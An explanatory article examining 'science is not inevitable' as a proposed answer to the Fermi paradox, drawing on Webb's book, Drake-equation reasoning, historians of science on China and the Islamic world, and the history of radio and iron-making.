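# "Science is not inevitable" as an answer to the Fermi paradox

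## The proposal and the paradox it answers

"Science is not inevitable" is one of many proposed answers to the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the expectation that other civilizations exist and the absence of any sign of them. The idea is that intelligent life may be common in the Galaxy, but most intelligent species never develop modern science. Without science they build no radio transmitters or spacecraft, so nobody in another star system can notice them. The British physicist Stephen Webb describes the idea under this name in *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens ... Where Is Everybody?* (2015), but rejects it.

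### The paradox and the Drake equation

The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked three colleagues "Where is everybody?" over lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico in the summer of 1950. They had been chatting about flying saucers on the way to lunch and understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. One of the three, Herbert York, later recalled that Fermi made some quick estimates and concluded that visitors should have reached Earth long ago and many times over. Fermi never published on the subject. The Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had described much the same puzzle in 1933, but it became a scientific dispute only in 1975, when Michael Hart argued in an astronomical journal that humans are the first civilization in the Galaxy.

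The silence is puzzling because the Galaxy is far older than the time a civilization would need to spread across it. It is about 13 billion years old and holds hundreds of billions of stars, many of them older than the Sun. A civilization that could travel between stars, even slowly, could spread across the whole Galaxy in some millions of years, so a single species with a modest head start would have been enough to fill it. A species could also reveal itself without travelling, by sending a strong enough radio signal.

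In 1961 the radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote down a product of factors as the agenda for the first scientific meeting on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI):

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

Here N is the number of civilizations in the Galaxy that others could detect now. The factors are:

- R, the number of stars that form each year
- f_p, the share of stars with planets
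- n_e, the number of planets suitable for life around each such star
- f_l, the share of suitable planets on which life begins
- f_i, the share of those on which intelligence evolves
- f_c, the share of planets with intelligent life on which a detectable technology develops
- L, the number of years for which such a civilization keeps signalling

Astronomers have good values for R and f_p but can only guess at the last four factors. Webb works through the guesses that an optimistic Fermi might have made: one new star a year, half of all stars with planets, two suitable planets around each of those, life and intelligence certain to follow, one intelligent species in ten able and willing to communicate, and a million years of signalling. He gives the result as a million civilizations, but his figures multiply to 100,000, which is still enough for a paradox.

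"Science is not inevitable" is a claim about f_c. With Webb's other guesses unchanged, N is a million times f_c, so f_c must be below one in a million for the expected number of detectable civilizations to drop below one. That would explain only today's silence. On the same guesses, a new intelligent species appears somewhere in the Galaxy every year, which makes billions over the Galaxy's history, and any one of them could have spread from star to star. To rule that out as well, f_c would have to be below one in several billion. If intelligence itself is rare, f_c can be much larger. For example, if only one living planet in ten thousand produces intelligence, an f_c below one in a hundred is enough to bring N under one.

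### Webb's argument

The first edition of the book, published in 2002, covered fifty solutions, and the second, published in 2015, covers seventy-five. Both sort the solutions into three groups: aliens are already here, they exist but we haven't noticed them, or they don't exist. In the second edition, these groups contain ten, forty and twenty-four solutions, and the seventy-fifth solution is Webb's own view that humans are alone. In the first edition, according to a review by the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2005) with the same title as the book, the groups are solutions 1 to 8, 9 to 30 and 31 to 49, and Webb's view is number 50.

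"Science is Not Inevitable" is Solution 72, on pages 319 to 321 of the 2015 edition, in the chapter headed "They Don't Exist". The placement is slightly odd because, if the proposal is right, aliens are abundant but none has a civilization that anyone could hear. Ćirković had a similar complaint about the 2002 edition, where Webb put a hypothesis about gamma-ray bursts under "we are alone" while granting that it allows for tens of thousands of civilizations at about the human stage.

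Webb credits the proposal to no particular scientist. He finds it implicit in thousands of science-fiction stories, and he guesses that people who offer it seriously have the history of science on Earth in mind. His argument comes down to four steps:

1. A species can make itself known across interstellar distances only if it has science, because only science supplies the knowledge needed to build a radio telescope or something equivalent.
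2. Intelligence, toolmaking, technology and language do not guarantee science.
3. Human history bears this out, since many advanced civilizations, China's among them, never developed modern science.
4. So the Galaxy may hold many intelligent species that nobody can hear.

Webb finds this hard to accept as an explanation of the paradox, because a delay of a few thousand years hardly matters on a cosmic timescale and a species has to invent science only once. In a review of *If The Universe is Teeming with Aliens… Where is Everybody?*, Alexander Cendrowski (2017) noted that Webb ends most entries in the first two groups by saying he is not convinced, which tilts the book towards the third. Webb also doubts Solution 72, even though it belongs to the third group, which he favours.

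A little algebra helps to show where the weight falls. Let s be the share of intelligent species that ever develop science, d the share of those that go on to a detectable technology, and e the share of all the others that get there without science. Then

f_c = s × d + (1 − s) × e

Step 1 in effect sets e to zero, so f_c can be no larger than s. For the argument to work, e must be very close to zero. If even one unscientific species in a thousand stumbled on a detectable technology, f_c would stay near one in a thousand however rare science was, and Webb's optimistic guesses would still leave about a thousand civilizations transmitting.

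Steps 2 and 3 have a different weakness. They show at most that s is less than one, which is all that "not inevitable" means. To resolve the paradox, s would have to be about one in a million, unless other factors also help explain it. Similarly, the fact that a coin can land tails doesn't explain a million tails in a row. Webb is suitably cautious in concluding that the Galaxy *may* be full of such species, but that possibility falls far short of an explanation.

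### Three words that need care

The argument also depends on the definition of intelligence. Webb mentions a working definition from SETI, the ability to operate a radio telescope, and remarks that by this definition humans became intelligent only within the last century. Solution 72 would then be impossible, because every intelligent species would have science and any rarity of science would be counted in f_i. So intelligence here has to mean a set of capacities, such as language, planning and abstract reasoning, that a species can have for tens of thousands of years before it builds a telescope.

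Science, in turn, has to mean modern science, which is the organised, cumulative study of nature by quantitative theory and experiment, as practised since the seventeenth century. Webb sometimes uses the word more loosely, and in one place he dates the dawn of modern science to the Greeks. The looser sense weakens the proposal, because if careful reasoning about the heavens counts as science, then science is more common among human civilizations, and having it no longer brings a species close to building a transmitter.

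Step 1 is that technology requires science, and step 2 is that technology does not guarantee science. The two are consistent because they use "technology" in different senses. In step 1 it means detectable technology, whose signals or effects someone could notice from another star system. In step 2 it means craft technology, the techniques that people find and improve by practice without a theory of why they work. How far craft technology can advance without science is an open question. Webb concedes elsewhere in the book that people have built aircraft and bridges by trial and error, though he would rather not use ones built that way.

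### Neighbouring solutions

Several other entries in the book also lead to a Galaxy that is full of life but silent. They are easy to confuse, but they differ in how far the aliens develop.

| Solution (2015 edition) | What the aliens have | Why nobody hears them |
|---|---|---|
| 68, toolmaking species are rare | Complex animal life | They cannot handle objects precisely enough to make tools |
| 70, human-level intelligence is rare | The cognition that many animals share | They cannot reason their way to physics |
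| 69, high technology is not inevitable | Tools | The tools stop improving |
| 72, science is not inevitable | Intelligence, language and craft technology | They never develop science |
| 33, a different mathematics | Intelligence and mathematics | Their mathematics is no use for building transmitters |
| 41, as good as it gets | Science at about the human level | There is little more for science to find, so they can broadcast no better than humans |

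In Solution 68, Webb takes tool use to reflect an animal's ability to manipulate things more than its cleverness, so even a very bright cow would never make tools. Plenty of animals use tools, and Kanzi, a captive bonobo, learned to strike sharp flakes from a stone within about a month of being shown how. Solution 70 concerns f_i. Only one of the perhaps 50 billion species that have lived on Earth has developed the intelligence to do physics, and Webb sees no evolutionary drive towards it.

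The most similar solution is Solution 69, where Webb's main evidence is the Neanderthals. They were skilled stoneworkers who could hold several tool designs in mind, yet over more than 100,000 years their tools did not improve significantly. A possible exception is a set of bone tools, of a type leatherworkers still use, that archaeologists found at Pech-de-l'Azé in south-western France. The tools are between 41,000 and 51,000 years old. Neanderthals may have invented them, but the dates are uncertain enough that they could have learned the idea from modern humans arriving in Europe. Webb adds that *Homo sapiens* was not obviously more inventive until about 40,000 years ago. Craft itself stalls in Solution 69, whereas in Solution 72 it may keep improving indefinitely, through metallurgy, architecture and medicine, without theory ever appearing.

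Unlike the species in Solution 72, the aliens in Solutions 33 and 41 have the habit of inquiry. An intelligent ocean-dweller in Solution 33 might study its surroundings with great care but never come across a right angle, so it has the wrong equipment. Ćirković thought this "rather incredible" as an answer to the paradox, and Webb doubts that it could hold for every species. The aliens in Solution 41 have a fully developed science, including knowledge of quarks and dark energy, but they are stuck because nothing further is within reach.

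Two imaginary species can test these distinctions. The first is a species of philosophers and artists who argue brilliantly and never run an experiment. They closely match Webb's "creatures excelling in the arts and philosophy", and they fit Solution 72 if they have hands of some sort and their crafts have not stalled. When a species would fail at several steps, the earliest failure explains its silence. If these philosophers live in the sea and cannot grip anything, Solution 68 is therefore the explanation, and their indifference to experiment adds nothing to it.

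A species with fine stone tools and no writing could fall under Solution 69 or Solution 72. If its tools have looked the same for 100,000 years, it belongs with the Neanderthals under Solution 69. But if its tools do change, and it has a rich language and a long oral tradition, nothing in Solution 69 applies to it. It still has no modern science, because it is hard to see how it could accumulate measurements and theories over generations without written records. Webb has no entry for writing, farming or cities, so Solution 72 has to cover them all by default, and his first example there, Aboriginal Australia, is a case of this kind. One way to separate the two solutions is to ask whether the species could learn the scientific method if somebody taught it. It could if it lacked only the practice, which was the obstacle in every human society, but not if it lacked the mental capacity, which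 is one possible reading of the Neanderthal record.

### Webb's later view

Webb remains unconvinced that the proposal is a complete answer, but he still treats science as part of the explanation. In a 2024 podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 258*, the host suggested toolmaking, intelligence, language and science as a series of early obstacles. Webb replied that their combined effect matters, not any single one, and he listed science among the human traits that he sees no reason to expect elsewhere. If he had to bet, he would bet that humans are alone. The closing chapter of the book similarly puts science at the end of a long list of conditions. The proposal is much easier to defend as one obstacle among many, because science then need not be especially improbable. Ten independent steps that each succeed one time in ten would together succeed one time in ten billion,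 and science could be one of the ten.

Webb also raised a possible obstacle to science unrelated to culture on The Jim Rutt Show. Isaac Newton arrived at his law of gravity with the help of the regular planetary orbits that Johannes Kepler had described. In a tightly packed planetary system such as TRAPPIST-1, the planets pull on one another so strongly that alien scientists might never find the pattern. Webb did not estimate how common such systems are. The obstacle may matter less than it first appears, because radio depends on electromagnetism, which physicists worked out with magnets and wires in laboratories. A species could therefore learn to broadcast without understanding how its planets move.

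## The argument from the history of science

The evidence for "science is not inevitable" comes almost entirely from Webb's third step, that many advanced human civilizations never developed modern science. He gives five examples in about a page:

- Aboriginal Australians have lived on their continent for up to 50,000 years, in a wide range of environments, without creating the techniques of modern science.
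- The Greeks made a start about 2,500 years ago, but an "intellectual snobbery" that ranked contemplation above experiment held them back. Almost 2,000 years passed before Galileo and Newton made the study of nature quantitative.
- The Arabic-speaking world had excellent mathematicians and preserved much of Greek astronomy.
- South American civilizations had architects who could build fantastic structures.
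- China was for many hundreds of years the most advanced civilization on Earth.

For China, Webb mentions a possible explanation from some writers, that the prevailing philosophy encouraged a "holistic" view of the world. Newton, by contrast, studied a few bodies as if nothing else existed, and Webb doubts that he would have succeeded if he had tried to describe all of nature at once.

None of these societies developed modern science on its own. Historians disagree about how close some of them came and why they went no further, and the answers affect how well the examples generalize to other planets.

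### Australia, Greece and the Arabic-speaking world

Archaeologists still argue about when people reached Australia. In 2017 Chris Clarkson and colleagues dated the first occupation of Madjedbebe, a rock shelter in the Northern Territory, to about 65,000 years ago. Sceptics put the arrival at 50,000 years ago or later, partly because Aboriginal Australians, like other people outside Africa, carry Neanderthal DNA from interbreeding that geneticists date to about 50,000 years ago.

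The older date makes little difference to Webb's argument, because nobody else had modern science during that time either. Europeans have had it for only the last 400 of the past 50,000 years. In 1600, Australia differed from Europe mainly in having no cities or writing, so its history may be better evidence about what leads to cities and writing than about how societies that have them develop science.

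Aboriginal people studied nature systematically. Duane Hamacher, an astronomer who works with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander elders, has documented detailed knowledge of the sky that people used to navigate and to tell when foods were in season. The Yolngu of Arnhem Land connect the tides with the phases of the Moon, a link that Galileo rejected. In a story from the Great Victoria Desert, the hunter Nyeeruna, whose body is the constellation Orion, has a hand that fills with fire and then loses it. Hamacher identifies the hand as Betelgeuse, a red star that brightens and fades, as John Herschel noticed in 1836. This knowledge isn't modern science, since it includes no quantitative theory, but it clearly required careful observation.

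Webb's remark about Greek snobbery is also too simple. In the second century, Ptolemy measured how much light bends as it passes between air, water and glass, and the physician Galen tied off the ureters of living animals to show that urine comes from the kidneys. The Greek-speaking world therefore had experiments but lacked a lasting community of researchers who expected experiments to settle their disputes.

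Most of what Arabic-speaking scholars did went beyond preserving Greek astronomy. Ibn al-Haytham, who worked in Cairo in the early eleventh century, put several lamps outside a dark room with a small opening and found a separate spot of light on the wall for each lamp. When he covered one lamp, only its spot disappeared. He concluded that light travels in straight lines and that beams can cross without mixing. His *Book of Optics* reached Europe in Latin translation, and Kepler later built on that tradition.

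Ibn al-Shatir, the fourteenth-century timekeeper of the Umayyad Mosque in Damascus, rebuilt Ptolemy's planetary models because they broke the rule that heavenly motions must be uniform and circular. His model of the Moon is mathematically the same as the one Copernicus used about 150 years later. The historian George Saliba argues in *Islamic Science and the Making of the European Renaissance* (2007) that Copernicus drew on this work. Nobody has found a manuscript that would prove it, and a minority of historians think Copernicus could have reached the same mathematical devices himself. Either way, astronomers in Damascus were still advancing their field centuries after Arabic science had supposedly ended. However, they kept the Earth at the centre, and their work did not develop into a general science of experiment and mathematics.

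Webb says too little about South America to support any conclusion. Fine buildings are evidence of craft rather than science, and the Inca empire was only about a century old when the Spanish destroyed it.

### China and the Needham question

Historians have argued most about China. The English biochemist Joseph Needham began publishing *Science and Civilisation in China* in 1954, and its volumes documented many techniques that China had before Europe, including printing, the compass and gunpowder. This led to the Needham question of why modern science arose in Europe and not in China, which had long been ahead in technology. Needham himself, as quoted in *Why the Scientific Revolution Did Not Take Place in China* (Sivin 1982), asked why "the mathematization of hypotheses about Nature" took off only in the West, at the time of Galileo.

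In his original proposal for the book, which The New Atlantis' *In Search of Chinese Science* quotes, Needham asked what "inhibiting factors" had prevented modern science from arising in Asia. That question makes sense only if science tends to appear unless something stops it, which is nearly the opposite of what Webb wants to show. If science is improbable, its presence in Europe needs a special explanation, but not its absence from China.

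Nathan Sivin, an American historian of Chinese science who contributed to Needham's series, thought the question was a mistake. He argued that historians can investigate why something happened, but not why it did not happen elsewhere. Smith (2023), in *A Tribute to Nathan Sivin*, sums up his objection in the question "Why wasn't China Europe?" Scholars had blamed a cumbersome bureaucracy, conservative elites and an education that prized literature, and there was no way to tell which explanation was right. Sivin called the debate "a shooting gallery in which anyone could fire a few rounds". He also doubted that other societies had wanted modern science before they needed it to survive.

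The "holistic" explanation has the same problem, and also one that Sivin found in similar claims about Daoism and Confucianism. Writers had long described Daoists as experimenters and Confucians as dogmatists. Smith recounts Sivin's reply that "Confucian" could cover everyone in traditional China with any social or intellectual standing, that "Daoist" covered an even larger and equally mixed group, and that the two groups overlapped. A philosophy can't explain what people did or didn't discover if nobody can tell which people held it.

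This objection weakens Webb's argument but doesn't refute it. If the Chinese weren't trying to create modern science, its absence in China is poor evidence that creating it is difficult. But the proposal requires societies that flourish for millennia without wanting science, and China would then be an example.

Sivin also argued that China did have a scientific revolution in the eighteenth century, by the criteria that historians of science use, but without the social consequences people expect of one. If so, science does not automatically transform a society, and the small factor might be d, the share of scientific species that go on to develop detectable technology. This revolution would not count as a second independent invention of science, though, because Chinese scholars before 1800 adopted Euclidean geometry, spherical trigonometry, logarithms and new algebraic notation from Europe,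 largely through Jesuit missionaries (Elman 2007, *China and the World History of Science*).

Elman thinks historians have been wrong to concentrate on China's "failure". He traces the idea partly to 1895, when Japan defeated China and writers on both sides reinterpreted the preceding centuries as a story of Chinese backwardness. He attributes part of the gap between Chinese and European science to the demise of the Jesuit order in the eighteenth century, which cut off China's main source of scientific news from Europe and delayed the arrival of calculus and mechanics by almost a century.

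Even the date of China's decline is uncertain. The economist Yasheng Huang and his collaborators have compiled two datasets of Chinese inventions going back to the fifth century BCE. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Reframing the Needham Question* (2025), they date the start of a substantial decline to the late sixth century, about a thousand years earlier than most accounts, and give the imperial examination system an important role in it. That date is hard to reconcile with the later invention of gunpowder, so much depends on how inventions are weighted in the datasets. The data also concern craft technology, which can advance or decline without much connection to science.

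### Why science came late, and in one region

Hsia and Schäfer (2019), in *History of Science, Technology, and Medicine*, describe a profession divided between those who still pursue the Needham question and those who reject its premises. Those still pursuing it include the Dutch historian H. Floris Cohen and the American sociologist Toby Huff. Their explanations are relevant to whether science would arise on other planets because each implies something about how easily history could have gone differently.

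Huff's *The Rise of Early Modern Science* (1993) gives an institutional explanation. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, European lawyers developed the idea of a corporation, a body with legal rights of its own. Universities became corporations, so they could govern themselves and set their own curriculum, and they made the study of nature a regular part of higher education. Islamic law had no equivalent, and Islamic colleges were charitable endowments devoted mainly to religious law, which left natural science to private teachers. In China, the state controlled entry to office through examinations on classical texts. Saliba has criticised this account, and Ibn al-Shatir, who was employed by a mosque, is a good counterexample. If Huff is right, science depended on a quirk of European law, though any society with courts and property might invent something similar.

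Cohen gives chance a larger role. In *How Modern Science Came into the World* (2010), he starts from two Greek traditions. Athenian philosophy explained everything from first principles, and Alexandrian mathematics dealt with abstract problems such as planetary positions. Renaissance Europe added a third tradition, close observation aimed at controlling nature. All three changed at nearly the same time, around 1600. Kepler and Galileo applied mathematics to the real world, Descartes explained nature by the motion of particles, and others, such as William Gilbert in his work on magnets, turned observation into experiment. The traditions merged over the following decades, most completely in Newton's work.

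A convergence like that sounds improbable, and Tararoyev and Semonkina's *Possible solution to the Fermi paradox* concludes that technological civilizations may be rare because their emergence depends on a combination of random and unique factors. But Cohen also argues that knowledge gets a new chance to develop whenever it moves into a different culture. Greek learning moved to Baghdad, then to medieval Europe, and then to Renaissance Italy, and the third move led to modern science. One success in three moves is a far higher rate than one in a million, though we can't tell from a single history whether Europe was lucky.

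The philosopher Michael Strevens comes closest to supporting Webb. In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), he argues that modern science depends on an "iron rule" that scientists must settle disputes by empirical evidence alone. Religion, philosophy or a sense of beauty may guide them privately, but none of these counts in a published argument. Newton followed the rule when he declined to guess at the cause of gravity and based his argument on how well his law fitted the observations.

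Strevens considers the rule irrational, because a sensible thinker would use every relevant consideration, and he thinks this is why clever people took so long to adopt it. The rule is useful because it leaves ambitious people with nothing to do but gather evidence, including evidence that would otherwise be too tedious for anyone to collect. He suggests that Europeans accepted the rule more readily after the Thirty Years' War, when they had learned to keep religion separate from other parts of public life.

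If science requires a rule that intelligent beings naturally resist, it could be rare even among species with universities and mathematics. However, the resistance may be peculiar to humans, and a species that enjoyed measurement for its own sake might not need the rule. The delay that Strevens explains, about 2,000 years, is also compatible with science being very likely in the end.

Philosophers call this the dispute between contingentism and inevitabilism. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, frames it as whether the history that scholars study is the only possible one. In a 2008 article in *Isis*, John Henry argued that two groups of scholars who usually disagree should both expect small changes to history to make no lasting difference. Positivists see science as progress towards the truth, so they should expect it to reach the same results by another route. Contextualists explain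 science by its broad cultural setting, so they shouldn't expect removing one person or event to change the outcome. A contextualist can allow that a wholly different culture might have produced a different result, but Henry thought nobody could work out what that result would have been.

Removing Newton from history is a small counterfactual change, and Leibniz's independent invention of calculus suggests that Europe would have managed without him. An alien species is the extreme case of a wholly different background. If Henry is right, the history of European science can't show whether such a species would develop science, which undermines confident claims on both sides.

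### One success in twenty

In the mid-1990s, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan disagreed about whether a search for alien signals could succeed, in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*. Mayr listed eight conditions for success and judged six of them improbable, including the condition that an alien civilization be able to send and receive signals. His evidence was that Earth has had at least 20 civilizations in the last 10,000 years, from Sumer and the Indus Valley to the Aztecs and Incas, and only one of them developed the technology to send signals into space. The anthropologist Irven DeVore made the same argument in Counterbalance's *Could E.T. Call Home?* but counted about 25 civilizations, so the total is clearly imprecise.

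Even taken at face value, Mayr's figure of one in twenty doesn't explain the silence. In his optimistic guesses, Webb already assumes that only one intelligent species in ten communicates, which gives 100,000 civilizations. Using Mayr's figure instead would still leave 50,000.

Mayr's figure also has the wrong unit. The Drake factor f_c is a share of planets with intelligent life, not of civilizations, and a planet can have many civilizations. Suppose that each one has an independent one-in-twenty chance of developing radio. The chance that at least one out of twenty succeeds is

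1 − (19/20)^20 ≈ 0.64

so nearly two-thirds of such planets would end up with a transmitter. Read this way, Mayr's own count makes a detectable technology more likely than not.

The astronomer Carl Sagan made a different objection. He accepted that only one major civilization had developed radio, but argued that this "says almost nothing" about how likely a civilization is to do so, because the same civilization was also ahead in weapons. According to Sagan, the Aztecs had a better astronomical calendar than the Western Europeans who destroyed them. Their destruction left no way to learn whether they would have built radio telescopes in a few more centuries or millennia. In his later replies, Mayr addressed several of Sagan's other points but not this one.

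Sagan's point applies even without conquest. Once one society has modern science, others can learn it, so they no longer have the chance to invent it independently. The count would be one in twenty whether the other nineteen civilizations had been a century or a million years from radio, so it provides almost no information about how hard the step is.

Mayr's twenty civilizations were also not separate trials, because several that he counted as failures contributed to the one success. European mathematicians used numerals from India, which they learned from Arabic sources, and European astronomers inherited Greek models that Arabic-speaking astronomers had spent centuries correcting. Printing and gunpowder were Chinese inventions, although historians debate how much European printing owed to China. It would be more accurate to treat Eurasia and North Africa as a single trial, which succeeded,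 and the Americas and Australia as two more, which Europeans interrupted.

This correction also weakens the case for inevitability. Ibn al-Haytham's optics and Chinese astronomy can't count as separate near misses if they belonged to the same network of ideas. Three trials, two of them unfinished, are compatible with almost any probability of success. The sample is also biased, because only a planet where a trial succeeded has anyone to count them.

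Repeated independent invention is good evidence that a step is likely for humans under the right conditions, and science has no such record. Farming, by contrast, began independently in at least half a dozen regions, including the Middle East, China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes. Most scholars think that writing arose independently at least three times, in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica.

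But repeated invention can only happen if the first version spreads slowly enough for others to invent their own. Farming took about 4,000 years to spread from Anatolia to Britain, and it did not cross the Pacific to Mexico before people there had developed their own. Modern science reached every inhabited continent within about three centuries. Mesoamericans began to write roughly 2,500 years after the Sumerians. If they had trailed Europe by the same interval in science, they would have invented it around the year 4100.

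## Whether detectable technology requires science

Webb gives only one sentence to the first step of his argument, that species without science never become detectable (e = 0 in the earlier formula). His example is the radio telescope, and the history of radio mostly supports him.

### Radio

As late as 1850 nobody knew that electromagnetic waves existed, as Hong notes in *Wireless* (2001). In the 1860s the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell gathered what others had learned about electricity and magnetism into a set of equations. He added a term of his own, by which a changing electric field produces a magnetic field. Michael Faraday had already found the reverse effect. With both effects in place, each field can regenerate the other, and the disturbance travels through empty space as a wave. In modern notation its speed is

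c = 1/√(μ₀ε₀)

where μ₀ and ε₀ are constants that set the strength of magnetic and electric forces. Physicists can find these on a laboratory bench without using any light. From an equivalent measurement that Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had made in 1856, Maxwell got a speed of about 311,000 kilometres per second, within 2% of a contemporary figure for the speed of light. He concluded that light was an electromagnetic wave. Nothing in the equations restricted the waves to the wavelengths of light, so much longer ones, now called radio waves, should exist too.

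Heinrich Hertz, a professor at Karlsruhe, produced radio waves in 1887 and 1888 to test Maxwell's theory. He made a spark jump between two metal rods, and smaller sparks appeared in a gap in a separate loop of wire several metres away. He measured the wavelength by bouncing the waves off a zinc sheet, and multiplying it by a calculated frequency gave a speed close to that of light. According to *Oliver Lodge and the Invention of Radio* (Rowlands 1994), Lodge found convincing evidence for the waves in Liverpool at the same time. Both men had studied Maxwell's work and knew what to look for.

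Guglielmo Marconi, who put radio waves to practical use, was closer to a craftsman. In 1895 he was 21, had not attended university and worked at his family's country house. He took the kinds of spark transmitter and detector that physicists had built for the laboratory, connected one side of each to the ground and the other to an aerial, and sent signals over 2.4 kilometres. Lodge had expected a limit of about half a mile (0.8 kilometres). In 1901 Marconi signalled across the Atlantic, although the waves would have been expected to travel straight out into space. Nobody yet knew about the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere that reflects them. Practice was by then well ahead of theory, but Marconi had started from the physicists' equipment. Emerson points out in *The Stage Is Set* that when Marconi and Ferdinand Braun received the Nobel Prize in 1909, the presentation speech paid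 tribute first to Faraday and Maxwell.

David Edward Hughes, a musician who had made his name with a printing telegraph, very nearly arrived at radio by practice alone. In 1879 he noticed that a microphone he had built responded whenever he interrupted an electric circuit up to 1,500 feet away. Linda Hall Library's *David Edward Hughes* concludes that he had apparently discovered electromagnetic waves some nine years before Hertz. In 1880 he showed the effect to a group from the Royal Society. The physicist George Stokes took it for ordinary induction, in which a changing magnetic field drives a current in a nearby wire, and Hughes gave up the experiments.

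One could blame the lack of a theory, since without one nobody in the room could tell a new phenomenon from an old one. One could equally blame the physicists, because a stubborn inventor with no experts to consult might have carried on and built a telegraph. The second reading counts against Webb, but only partly, because Hughes relied on batteries, coils and a telephone, which came out of eighty years of research by Alessandro Volta, Faraday and others. His case suggests that radio could have arrived before Maxwell's theory, but not that it could have arrived before science.

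Early radio was also far from detectable at interstellar distances. Marconi's long waves crossed the Atlantic to Newfoundland because the ionosphere reflected them back to Earth. Signals began to escape into space in quantity with television and radar, which needed powerful electronic valves. Lee de Forest invented an amplifying valve, the Audion, in 1906, largely by trial and error, and he believed that it needed the gas left inside to work. It stayed weak and erratic until about 1912, when physicists at AT&T and General Electric, who understood electrons better, pumped the gas out.

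### Ironbridge and Chinese iron

Webb's second example, Abraham Darby's smelting of iron with coke instead of charcoal, works against him. Webb dates the industrial revolution from Darby's work in 1709, at what is now Ironbridge, and remarks that the world was still absorbing Newton's books at the time. But Darby owed nothing to Newton, whose mechanics and optics are no help with a blast furnace. He was a brass founder who had been apprenticed to a maker of malt mills, and maltsters already dried their grain over coke because the fumes of raw coal spoiled the beer. He was also lucky that the local coal was low in sulphur, which makes iron brittle. Chemists did not work out how carbon distinguishes wrought iron, steel and cast iron until the 1780s.

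Darby was typical of the period. In *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2005) writes that it is very difficult to show that the science of Galileo and Newton directly affected the main inventions of the industrial revolution. A few inventions did depend on scientific discoveries, but most of the relevant physics and chemistry came too late.

Webb contrasts Darby with a centuries-old ironworks in China that was closing at the same time because the Chinese "thought they had no further need of it". He doesn't name the ironworks or cite a source. The best-known closure was that of the state ironworks at Zunhua, near Beijing, in 1581, after which the Ming government bought its iron from private producers. The Chinese iron industry as a whole continued. Foshan in the south was a major centre of ironware in the eighteenth century, and when the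 German geographer Ferdinand von Richthofen toured Shanxi in 1870, its furnaces still supplied much of northern China.

The contrast also fails because Chinese ironmasters were already smelting with coal or coke in the eleventh century, some 600 years before Darby. If coke set off the industrial revolution, as Webb believes, the revolution should have started under the Song dynasty. He is actually comparing two craft industries, neither of which had a theory of iron.

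### Knowing that and knowing why

Craft can clearly achieve a lot, but it may not be enough to build a transmitter. In *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology*, Mokyr (2005) distinguishes prescriptive knowledge (instructions for doing something) from propositional knowledge (facts and beliefs about nature). Every technique rests on some propositional knowledge, but this may be only that the technique works. He describes the world before 1750 as one of "iron-making without metallurgy" and "medical practice without microbiology". That world still produced the mechanical clock, spectacles and movable type.

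Mokyr makes two claims that support Webb. The first is that some techniques, such as magnetic resonance imaging and computer-assisted design, can't emerge until people know a good deal about why they would work. The second is that other techniques can emerge by luck but then stop improving, because an inventor who doesn't know why something works can't tell which changes will help and wastes effort on things that are impossible. Newton, for example, spent years on alchemy. The Audion fits the second claim well. When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) gave Mokyr half of that year's economics prize for this work, it said that innovations keep building on one another only when people have scientific explanations of why they work.

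There is decent historical evidence for a stall. Before the industrial revolution, bursts of invention temporarily raised living standards before growth levelled off. In Conversations with Tyler's *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth* (2026), Mokyr cites a count of innovations in Needham's volumes on China, which found almost none after 1400. But stagnation in China may have had political causes, and a few thousand years of human history cannot show that e is as low as one in a million, the value Webb's optimistic guesses require.

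Propositional knowledge is also a much wider category than modern science. Eighteenth-century Europeans measured and tabulated the properties of heat, metals and soils long before they could explain them, and Mokyr thinks these catalogues contributed a lot to technological progress. A species that kept careful records might therefore develop more advanced technology than Darby's generation had, without any theory like Newton's. Its beliefs need not even be true. People drained swamps to get rid of the "bad air" they blamed for malaria, and this worked because mosquitoes breed in swamps.

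Nikola Tesla's work shows that a wrong theory can be useful but can also mislead. He built excellent high-frequency equipment, but Wunsch (2017), in *Paradigm Lost*, uses a 1919 article by Tesla to argue that he never absorbed Maxwell and Hertz's account of radio waves. Tesla thought that wireless signals travelled mainly through the ground, and his plan to send power around the world that way failed.

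Technology can also lead to science, which complicates Webb's second step more than his first. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) describes a loop in which science and technology feed each other. Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643, Otto von Guericke built a vacuum pump, and Denis Papin's model steam engine followed. Better microscopes in the nineteenth century let biologists see bacteria. Telegraphy had a similar effect on physics, according to a book by Bruce Hunt reviewed in Inference's *Agents in the Ether*, because signals smeared out in long undersea cables and physicists had to understand why. If this is typical, a species whose crafts keep improving will keep running into puzzles that push it towards science. It would then be hard to remain for very long at Webb's stage of sophisticated technology without science.

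### Signals and starships without science

A species might also be detectable without radio. In *The social science perspective on the Fermi paradox*, Shkurko (2024) imagines a society that has no advanced science but firmly controls a large territory for a very long time. It could build monuments visible from space, or coordinate its farming for centuries to change how much light its planet reflects or the chemical composition of its air, as a one-way signal. He suggests that two such societies with simple telescopes could even hold an "at least interplanetary" conversation.

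He doesn't say why he stops at interplanetary distances, but the optics explain it. A farming pattern 1,000 kilometres wide would be visible from Mars through a small telescope when the two planets are close. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 700,000 times further away, and resolving the same pattern from there would take a telescope about 27 kilometres across. Any realistic instrument would show the planet only as a dot, perhaps ten billion times fainter than its star. Monuments are even harder to see than farmland. Resolving an Egyptian pyramid even from Venus or Mars would take a mirror more than 100 metres wide, although Shkurko says the pyramids are visible from other planets with current technology.

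Changing the air is the most promising of Shkurko's methods, because gases alter the spectrum of a planet's light even when the planet appears only as a dot. Cattle and rice paddies give off methane, but natural wetlands do too, so a distant astronomer might correctly infer life without suspecting farming. With current telescopes, Shkurko's society would be undetectable, as Webb's argument requires, though much better telescopes might detect it.

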